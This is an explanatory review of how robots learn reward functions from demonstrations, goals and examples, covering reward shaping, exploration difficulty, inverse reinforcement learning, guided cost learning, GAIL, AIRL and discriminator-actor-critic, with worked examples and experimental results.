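# Learning reward functions for robots from demonstrations and goals, and the limits set by exploration

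## What a learned reward must do, and what makes exploration hard

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule called the reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the total score. Video games come with a reward function but robots do not, as Ibarz, Tan and colleagues observe in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and for most physical tasks one is hard to write. Since 2000, researchers have therefore tried to infer the reward function from things a person can supply more easily, such as recordings of the task or pictures of the finished result.

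A learned reward can be right about success and still be useless for training. Suppose it recognises only the finished task. If the robot never happens to finish the task while practising, every attempt gets the same score and the algorithm can't learn from them. Someone or something has to find the first success, and that search is called exploration. It means trying behaviour whose outcome is unknown in order to find behaviour that earns more reward. Some learned rewards help with this search, while others leave the robot to succeed by chance.

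### Stacking one brick on another

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. In this task, it consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the point where the fingertips would meet. An *action* is a list of nine speeds, one for each joint and finger. The *policy*, a neural network, takes in the state and outputs an action every 50 milliseconds. Each attempt, called an *episode*, ends after 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and the arm then starts again from a new random position. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon*.

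Each step earns a reward r. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the episode, usually with later ones counting for a little less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) used 0.98 for a similar block-stacking task. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

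The simplest version of the Lego task gave a reward of 1 for a completed stack and 0 for everything else. With this *sparse* reward alone, the arm made no progress on the full task. A *dense* reward changes before the task is complete, so it can indicate progress. Popov and colleagues built one in steps. When they added a reward of 0.25 for lifting the first brick at least 3 cm off the table, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. With a further reward for bringing the fingers close to the brick, it learned to grasp much faster but still did not learn to stack. It learned to stack only after they also added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second.

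### Why the reward is hard to write

That reward took several attempts to design. One version led the arm to grip the brick in a way that prevented stacking. Under another, the arm held the brick and never placed it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In a third case, the arm flipped the brick over because the formula measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick.

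All this happened in a simulator, where the program can look up the bricks' positions. On a physical robot, somebody has to measure them. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier projects had installed to take such measurements: thermal cameras to follow poured liquid, motion capture to follow objects, and accelerometers to sense a door. If the robot learns from camera images, an engineer who wants to compute a reward from those images must first build the perception system that learning from images was supposed to make unnecessary. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that hand-made dense rewards still take a lot of work to design and break when the objects or surroundings change.

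Physical contact makes rewards harder to get right, because a camera may not show the quantity that matters, such as force. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a robot on it and revises the code. In a simulated task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one resulting policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Rewards written by language models usually beat human-written ones on benchmarks, but a person also wrote the benchmark's reward, and it can be wrong too. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, a scripted policy that hopped facing backwards scored about as well as the trained ones.

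Even experts often write rewards that lead to the wrong behaviour. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to write a reward for a simple grid world, in which an agent should keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. For 53% of them, the policy that maximised their reward was not the one they wanted. The practitioners tended to score each situation by how good it looked on its own. But the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a small reward for having drunk, collected at every step, can add up to more than the agent would earn by walking to the food.

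A person can instead supply one of several kinds of input. A full *demonstration*, a recorded run of the task, gives the most information. People usually make one by moving the arm by hand or steering it remotely, which Singh and colleagues describe as slow and unintuitive. A *goal state* is a single target, such as a photograph of one particular brick sitting on another. *Success examples* are a collection of states or images in which the task is already done, without the actions that led there, so they can cover many acceptable outcomes. A person can also answer yes or no when the robot presents an image and asks whether it shows success; in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, 25 to 75 such answers were enough for a training run. A written instruction takes the least work, but it needs a model that already connects words with images, such as the one that Krack, Jülg and colleagues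 (2026) trained in *Rewarding DINO*. All of these take less work than a demonstration, but only a demonstration shows how to reach the goal, so with the other inputs the robot has to get that information elsewhere.

### Recognising success and leading the robot towards it

A reward therefore has to do two things. It must score the finished task higher than anything that merely resembles it, and it must guide the robot there by scoring more promising unfinished states higher. A correct sparse reward identifies success perfectly but provides no guidance towards it. A dense reward is meant to do both with one number, so an error in the guidance can also make it misidentify success. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), rewards that estimate progress from images typically fail because the policy drifts towards states that look plausible but are not successes.

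The standard cautionary example is a simulated bicycle, reported by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. They rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical version in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore nets +2 and a step back −1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever gains +1 each time and eventually collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

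Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. Then, for a move from s to s′, add to the ordinary reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. In the bicycle example, with potentials that rise by 3 per step, going forward and back again now gives a total reward of −2.

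This bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their order stays the same. The best action in each state also stays the same, because the optimal action values under the new reward are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state.

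Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any change other than potential-based shaping may make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the task. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but the proof doesn't show how to find a good potential. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the optimal value function, the best return still obtainable from each state, and anyone who had that would already have solved the task. Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for several common algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as starting with different initial estimates of Q. How much this kind of shaping helps therefore depends on how good a guess the potential is. Most successful robot learning has used direct bonuses with no such guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running.

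### How long until the first success?

The difficulty of exploration can be measured by p, the probability that the starting policy completes the task in one episode. With a sparse reward, the policy gets no useful learning signal before its first success, so p stays roughly constant until then. The first success then takes 1/p episodes on average, and the probability that n episodes contain no success is (1 − p)ⁿ.

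If each episode succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the first success takes 100 episodes on average. But 100 episodes will all fail about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and getting a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 episodes. The same formula limits what we can conclude from a run of failures. A policy that succeeds 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing 100 times in a row. This caution applies equally to tests of large pretrained policies.

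Random success becomes very unlikely when a task needs many correct choices in a row. If a robot must turn left or right 20 times and only one sequence of turns earns a reward, random play finds that sequence on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. At 7.5 seconds per episode, that is 91 days of continuous practice for one success. If a dense reward marked each correct turn, the solution would be the same, but a learner that remembered its mistakes would need at most 21 episodes, one for a wrong guess at each turn and one for the success.

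Common exploration methods do little better than random play on such problems. The simplest is ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that with this kind of randomness, learning time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their test case, called deep sea, gives a positive reward only if every one of N actions is right. The median learning time of ε-greedy on deep sea is at least 2ᴺ, a bound that *Langevin DQN* (2020) restates. Such problems require what Osband and colleagues call deep exploration, which means accepting several unrewarding steps now because they may allow the agent to learn something later.

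Adding random noise to a robot arm's movements is a poor way to discover a grasp. Independent pushes in random directions mostly cancel out, so the hand's distance from its starting point typically grows with the square root of the number of pushes. After 50 pushes, it is about as far away as seven pushes in a straight line would take it. To grasp a block, the hand must keep descending over it with its fingers open, close them at the right height, and keep them closed all the way up. A small error in position at contact can change the outcome completely. Nair and colleagues put the chance of grasping a block by random actions at "close to 0". Without demonstrations, their baseline succeeded 0% of the time at placing a single block on another under a sparse reward. Longer tasks are harder still because the probabilities of completing each stage multiply. If reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying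 and releasing each succeeded by chance one time in ten, the whole sequence would succeed once in 100,000 attempts.

The Lego experiments support this. Popov and colleagues found that the arm could learn either half of the task from a sparse reward, but not both halves together. The first successful policies appeared after about 2,000 episodes for grasping, and after about 1,300 for stacking a brick that was already in the gripper. This matters when interpreting reports of fast learning on real robots. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a physical arm learned to stack Lego blocks in less than two hours, but it started with the block in its grip, so it never had to discover how to grasp it.

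Engineers often address this problem by raising p before learning begins. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping system whose first 200,000 attempts came from a hand-written script that succeeded about 15 to 30% of the time. That rate is poor for a finished robot but enough for exploration, since even at 15% the script succeeds about once every seven attempts. The trained policy eventually reached 96%. They also argue against relying on noise because uncorrelated random actions make an arm jerk, which can damage its gearbox and motors.

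Another approach rewards the robot for novelty by adding a bonus to the task reward that is larger in unfamiliar states. If the states are few enough to count, the bonus can be 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far. Counting doesn't work with camera images, because almost no image ever occurs twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the count with a prediction error. One neural network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on the observations collected so far. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. The random network always gives the same output for the same image, which removes one source of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next keeps watching a screen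 of static. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the bonus alone led the agent through more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. However, most of these experiments used nearly two billion frames, which a single robot would need about three years to collect at one frame every 50 milliseconds. The bonus is also hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that it does not correspond to a number of visits and shrinks at a rate that depends on how the network happens to train. A more basic problem for a robot arm is that a new state may bring it no closer to completing the task, since a brick knocked off the table can be just as novel as one lifted into the air.

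## Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations, 2000 to 2016

The first methods for learning a reward used full demonstrations, the richest kind of input. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL reverses the usual problem by starting from a policy, or recordings of one, and looking for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. In the basic version, the learner lacks only the reward and knows everything else about the task, including the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state.

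A robot could instead copy the demonstrator's actions directly, without inferring a reward. Stanford University's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* illustrate the drawback with the example of driving across a city. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a certain junction, but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that infers the expert's preference for fast roads without stop signs can plan a route from anywhere. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the argument more generally, calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They described this as a presupposition of the whole field, but it turned out to be only partly true of the rewards that robots learned.

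### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Take a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. At each step an agent moves left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The demonstrator starts at A, walks right to C and stays there by pushing against the wall. Each step pays the reward of the cell the agent is in, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Working out the returns shows that always going right is optimal exactly when

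R(C) ≥ R(B) and R(A) ≤ 0.1·R(B) + 0.9·R(C).

The first condition makes staying at C at least as good as stepping back, and the second makes leaving A at least as good as waiting there. Every reward in this table meets both conditions:

| Reward for A, B, C | What a learner starting at A gets from it |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No signal, wherever it goes |
| 0, 0, 1 | No signal until it reaches C |
| 0, 1, 2 | More reward with each step towards C |
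| 0, −5, 1 | A penalty for the first step towards C |

The all-zero reward explains the demonstration only because it makes every behaviour optimal. The other three make the demonstrated behaviour the only optimal one, so a test of optimality can't distinguish them. They would be very different to learn from, though, because one is sparse, one guides the learner to C, and one drives it back towards A. An inferred reward can therefore be fully consistent with the expert's behaviour without helping exploration.

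Ng and Russell found the general form of these conditions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, reproduces. Suppose the demonstrated policy takes action a₁ in every state. It is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here R is the list of rewards, P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the return from each state under the demonstrated policy. Each condition compares taking a₁ now with taking a now and then following the policy. Because the conditions are linear in R, a standard linear programming solver can search the rewards that satisfy them.

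To pick one reward, Ng and Russell maximized the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best, minus a penalty for the total size of the rewards. The penalty pushes most rewards to zero. In the corridor, with rewards limited to the range −1 to 1 and the gaps added up over the cells, a light penalty gives −1, −1, 1, a moderate one gives 0, 0, 1 and a heavy one gives all zeros. Preferring a compact reward therefore also favors sparse rewards. This did no harm in 2000, because the learner knew the transition probabilities and could calculate the best policy.

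### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng got round the ambiguity by giving up on finding the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state. Their driving simulator had 15 features: five for the car's lane, counting both roadsides, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane. An engineer chooses the features, and only the weights w are unknown. The expected return of a policy π is then

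w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The vector μ(π), the policy's *feature expectations*, records how much of each feature the policy collects. If the learner's vector is within a distance ε of the expert's vector μ_E, then their returns differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without knowing what the expert was after. The algorithm has four steps:

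1. Estimate μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

The result is a set of policies. A person can test them and choose one, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to μ_E.

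Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds before the loop ends, and the number of demonstrations needed, depend on the number of features and not the number of states. Their bound on demonstrations is very loose. By that bound, coming within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% confidence would take about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features and γ = 0.99. In an experiment on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, a handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert, while methods that copied actions needed far more. In the driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned weight for collisions was +0.234 in that style and −0.077 in the polite one. The weights made sense here, but the proof covers only the policy's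 performance.

Step 4 requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem again in every round of the loop. On the grid, Abbeel and Ng did this with value iteration, which stores a value for each of the 16,384 cells and repeatedly recalculates it from the values of the cells that an action can lead to. These updates spread the value of a reward in a far corner across the grid, so no agent has to find the reward by exploring. The grid's rewards were sparse, since each region had a 90% chance of being worth nothing, but this caused no difficulty. A robot arm with no model of its surroundings would have to carry out step 4 by trial and error, which failed for the Lego arm when its reward was sparse.

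### Helicopter aerobatics

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, applied the method to a real six-kilogram competition helicopter. It performed repeated flips, repeated rolls and two kinds of funnel, a maneuver in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle while steeply tilted. The reward had 24 features, and the hard part was weighting them against one another. The features were the squares of the errors relative to a target flight path, the accumulated errors, the control inputs and the changes in those inputs.

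The researchers recorded a human pilot and ran the feature-matching algorithm, but the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly. They set the weights by hand instead, adjusting those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, about an hour of hand-tuning gave a controller that worked in simulation but oscillated in the air. The pilot's flips did not oscillate, so the researchers increased the penalty on changes in the controls. The flights support comparing a robot's features with an expert's, but they are much weaker evidence for the algorithm that automates the comparison.

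Algorithms of the time explored by steering towards states that their model predicted badly, which Abbeel and colleagues note would invariably crash a helicopter. They instead had the pilot fly first and used the data to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the helicopter's accelerations from its motion and the control inputs. For flips and rolls, five minutes of upright flight was enough. A planner then used the model to compute a controller, and the team tested it in the air, trying on every flight to fly well rather than to explore. If the controller failed, they added the data from that flight to the model and planned again, which took three rounds at most. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can hold that accuracy for one or two circuits.

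Even with a model and a dense reward, the planner needed a reasonable starting point. It makes small corrections to a flight path, and the hand-drawn target for flips and rolls was so far from anything a helicopter can fly that the corrections did not converge. The researchers solved this by first planning in a fictitious model where the helicopter moves almost directly to its target, then gradually changing that model into the real one.

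Later the team stopped drawing target paths by hand. For *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) had the pilot fly each manoeuvre about ten times and kept roughly the best five flights. Their algorithm aligned these flights in time and inferred the path the pilot had been aiming for. The reward then penalised distance from that path, and a wide range of weights worked. During in-place rolls, the spread in the helicopter's position fell from about 4.6 to 2.3 metres. In the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Every attempt at it with a hand-drawn path had failed, but the first flight with the inferred path succeeded. This reward guides the helicopter at every instant, but it describes one particular flight, whereas the argument for IRL had been that a reward captures what the expert wants and leaves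 the route open.

### Giving every path a probability

Feature matching has an ambiguity of its own, because many different policies can have the same feature expectations. It also struggles with experts who are inconsistent, since no single reward may make all their choices optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by modelling the expert as a probability distribution over whole paths. Many distributions match the expert's average feature counts. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path more than the matching requires. When each action has a certain outcome, that distribution is

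P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ is the sum of the features along it, and θ holds the reward weights. The normalising term Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Learning means finding the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of their average log-probability, which is the direction in which to adjust θ, is

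f̃ − Σₛ Dₛfₛ,

where f̃ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, fₛ holds the features of state s, and Dₛ is the number of visits to s that the current weights predict. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model expects, its weight goes up, and otherwise it goes down. Suppose there are two routes to work and drivers take the motorway 80% of the time. With a weight of zero the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight rises. It settles at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the prediction reaches 80%. The all-zero reward no longer explains everything, because it now predicts that drivers choose at random.

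The part of the ambiguity that matters for exploration remains. Without discounting, the potential-based bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell adds the same amount to every path between a given start and a given end. This multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels out. A reward given only at the goal and a version of it with added guidance along the way can therefore assign the same probability to every demonstration, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

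The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so a program cannot find Dₛ by listing them all. Ziebart and colleagues computed it in two passes. The backward pass starts from the possible end states and computes, for each state, the total weight of all paths that continue from it. The ratios between these totals give the probability of each action. The forward pass begins at the start state, follows those probabilities step by step and adds up the expected visits to each state. Both passes go through every state and use the transition probabilities.

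Ziebart and colleagues took the transition probabilities from a map of the roads around Pittsburgh, which they modelled as more than 300,000 states, one per road segment. They learned the preferences of 25 taxi drivers from GPS data covering 100,000 miles. When the model was given the start and destination of a trip it had not trained on, its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 75% for an earlier IRL method and 72% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement was modest, and the task was only to predict where people would drive, so no vehicle had to learn to reach a destination.

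Bayesian IRL handles the ambiguity by assigning a probability to every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, such as one in which a few states have high reward and most have little. They then weight each reward R by exp(α ΣQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)), where the sum runs over the observed choices, Q* is the best return still obtainable after each one, and α expresses confidence in the expert. If a single policy is needed, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss.

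Calculating Q* requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation by moving between neighbouring rewards and updating the previous optimal policy with a few extra steps of calculation. They tested the method on problems with 10 to 1,000 states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was the first to extend samplers of this kind to continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

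### Guided cost learning

An arm that handles plates and cups has continuous states and nothing like a road map, so neither of Ziebart's two passes is possible. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the maximum-entropy formula and changed two things. A neural network that reads the robot's state directly replaced the weighted sum of hand-made features, and samples of the robot's own motion replaced the exact calculation of Z. They worked with a cost c, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so that a motion τ has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z. Training minimises

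(average of c over the demonstrations) + log(average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over the samples).

Minimising the first term lowers the cost of the demonstrator's motions, while minimising the second, the estimate of log Z, raises the cost of the robot's motions. Dividing by q(τ), the probability that the robot's controller would produce motion τ, corrects for the controller producing some motions more often than others.

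The estimate is good only if the samples include low-cost motions, since these contribute most to Z. Finding such motions is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so Finn and colleagues alternated between learning the cost and improving the controller. The robot makes a few attempts, the network updates the cost using all attempts so far, and the controller takes a limited step towards lower cost before the next attempts. Limiting the step keeps the controller from over-optimizing an early, inaccurate cost. As the controller improves, it produces more of the low-cost samples needed to estimate Z. The method therefore avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each intermediate cost.

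A network with thousands of parameters can fit twenty or thirty demonstrations in many ways. To narrow the choice, Finn and colleagues added a penalty on costs that change abruptly over time and another that pushes the cost to fall steadily during each demonstration. The second penalty rests on the assumption that a demonstration makes continual progress, so it favours a dense reward over a sparse one. The second penalty improved results in three of four simulated comparisons, and the smoothness penalty improved them in all four. Without the smoothness penalty, a simulated arm never got a peg into its hole.

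They then tested the method on a PR2, a research robot, directly controlling the motor torques of its seven-jointed arm. In one task, the arm had to place a plate gently in a given slot of a dish rack. In the other, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another. The robot located the second cup using visual features that a separate network had learned from camera images. People demonstrated both tasks by moving the arm by hand. The appendix lists 20 demonstrations for the plate and 30 for pouring, while the main text gives 25 to 30 for both. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also estimates Z from samples but does not adapt the samples as it learns.

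| | Plate in rack | Pouring almonds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20 | 30 |
| Robot attempts while learning the cost | 90 | 75 and 130, for two cup positions |
| Success of the controller trained alongside the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Success of a new controller trained on the finished cost | 100% | 34% |
| Success of relative entropy IRL | 0% | 10% |

The plate task counted as a success if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot, and pouring was scored by the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup. A hand-written cost for the plate task had produced motion forceful enough to crack a plate. In pouring, a simpler cost without the neural network's hidden layers scored 0%, which suggests that the task needed the more flexible cost. Attempts to learn a cost from raw camera pixels failed because too many different costs fitted the data.

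The fall from 84.7% to 34% suggests that a reward is not always the transferable part of what a robot learns. For the plate, the finished cost could train new controllers for other slots. For pouring, the procedure for learning the cost was more reusable than the cost itself. Training from scratch on the finished cost mostly failed, and the robot did far better when it kept learning the cost while practising with the new cup position. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can simply keep the policy and discard the cost.

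### The search inside the loop

These methods would have needed a great deal of practice if they had relied on trial and error. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds of their loop for each driving style. If each round took as long as the Lego arm needed to start grasping, learning a reward for grasping alone would take 60,000 episodes, or 125 hours of continuous practice.

The early systems avoided this problem because they could calculate good behaviour or start close to it. According to teaching slides from Brown University (2024), feature matching assumes that the transition probabilities are known well enough to compute the best policy for any given reward. The grid and the taxi model met this assumption exactly, and Bayesian IRL also kept to small state spaces. The helicopter system came close enough by using a fitted model, a planner and a pilot who had already flown the aircraft. In all these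 cases, the outcome did not depend on how likely a random policy was to succeed.

Guided cost learning had no model in advance and relied on a good starting point. On the PR2, learning began with a controller fitted to the demonstrations, which already moved the arm roughly along their average path. The plate and the cup were also already in the gripper, so the robot never had to discover how to grasp them. A good start was not sufficient, since relative entropy IRL had the same starting controller and still scored 0% and 10%. But none of the PR2 experiments tested learning without one.

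If no sample resembles a demonstration, the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without changing its estimate of Z, and the loss falls without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently when they trained on small batches, and they prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the samples. That keeps the loss finite but does not bring the robot closer to the goal. A later proof shows that solving the inner problem by interaction alone can take exponentially many attempts. The methods that came next took their reward from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's, but still relied on reinforcement learning to find behaviour that scored well.

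## Adversarial imitation and the local optima it can create

A robot that only has to act like the expert may not need to know what the expert wanted. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that if nothing restricts the reward, maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert. They therefore trained the policy to match those frequencies directly, without first recovering a reward, using a discriminator as the only source of feedback.

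### Two networks with opposite aims

The method, known as GAIL, borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. In GAIL the policy produces behaviour, and the discriminator takes in a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the policy to lower it:

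(average of log D over the demonstrations) + (average of log(1 − D) over the robot's attempts).

Each round has three steps:

1. The robot makes some attempts with its current policy.
2. The discriminator takes one small step towards classifying those attempts and the demonstrations correctly.
3. Every step of the attempts receives the reward −log(1 − D), and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to earn more of it.

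Ho and Ermon labelled the two classes the other way round, but most modern software uses the labelling given here, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

Later methods often use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. If the expert produces a pair with frequency e and the robot produces it with frequency p, the best possible discriminator outputs D = e/(e + p), and the reward is log(e/p). A pair that the expert produces four times as often as the robot has a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and one that the robot produces four times as often as the expert has a reward of −1.39. Once the frequencies match, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for every pair. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with the robot's current behavior, so it can't be used afterwards as a reward for training another robot.

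Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control problems, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, and each contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's score. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state, never exceeded 60% of the expert's score.

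The usual explanation is that small mistakes in cloning add up. One wrong movement takes the robot to a state that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes a larger mistake. A robot trained with GAIL reaches such states during training and gets less reward there, so it learns to avoid them or recover. Walking and running also suit the method because a gait repeats the same few movements, so a robot that manages one good stride has already matched much of the data.

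The comparison favored GAIL, though, because the demonstrations kept only one step in every 20. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning does about as well with complete recordings. GAIL also needed a great deal of practice, about as much as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward. Ho and Ermon describe their method as exploring randomly to find out which actions bring it closer to the expert, so the demonstrations replaced the reward but did not remove the need to explore.

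### Separating the task from the guidance

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, tries to get a reusable reward out of the same contest. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The program can look this up, so only f is learned. The reward log D − log(1 − D) then simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Unlike GAIL's signal, f does not vanish when training converges.

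But f may still mix the task with guidance that only works in the surroundings where the robot learned it. Fu and colleagues separated the two by writing

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms are the potential-based bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell. If the outcome of each action is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to a constant. So h becomes the ideal potential only once the robot has learned the task.

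Fu and colleagues keep g and discard h when they move to a new environment. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on g learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 315 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant. Transfer works because g leaves out the guidance, so a robot trained on g may face the original exploration problem again. This did not hurt the ant, which could earn reward for progress at every step, but a stacking task in which g rewards only the finished stack would be as hard to explore as before.

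On tasks without such changes, GAIL and AIRL performed about equally. With 50 demonstrations, GAIL scored 1,359 on the ant task and AIRL scored 1,239, compared with the expert's 1,538.

### Fewer attempts, and a bias in the reward

GAIL could learn from as few as 200 recorded steps of expert behaviour but needed up to 25 million steps of practice, which would take two weeks of continuous running at 50 milliseconds per step. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the practice by a factor of about ten with discriminator-actor-critic (DAC). GAIL discards each batch of attempts after one update, whereas DAC stores everything the robot has done in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. DAC is therefore *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from behaviour produced by other policies. The discriminator also draws on the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the robot's past policies.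 In principle this requires a correction, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method worked well without one.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that part of GAIL's success had nothing to do with the demonstrations. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a robot can collect more reward simply by making the episode last longer. If the episode ends when a walking robot falls, this encourages the robot to stay upright. When they replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, a simulated one-legged hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, without using any demonstrations.

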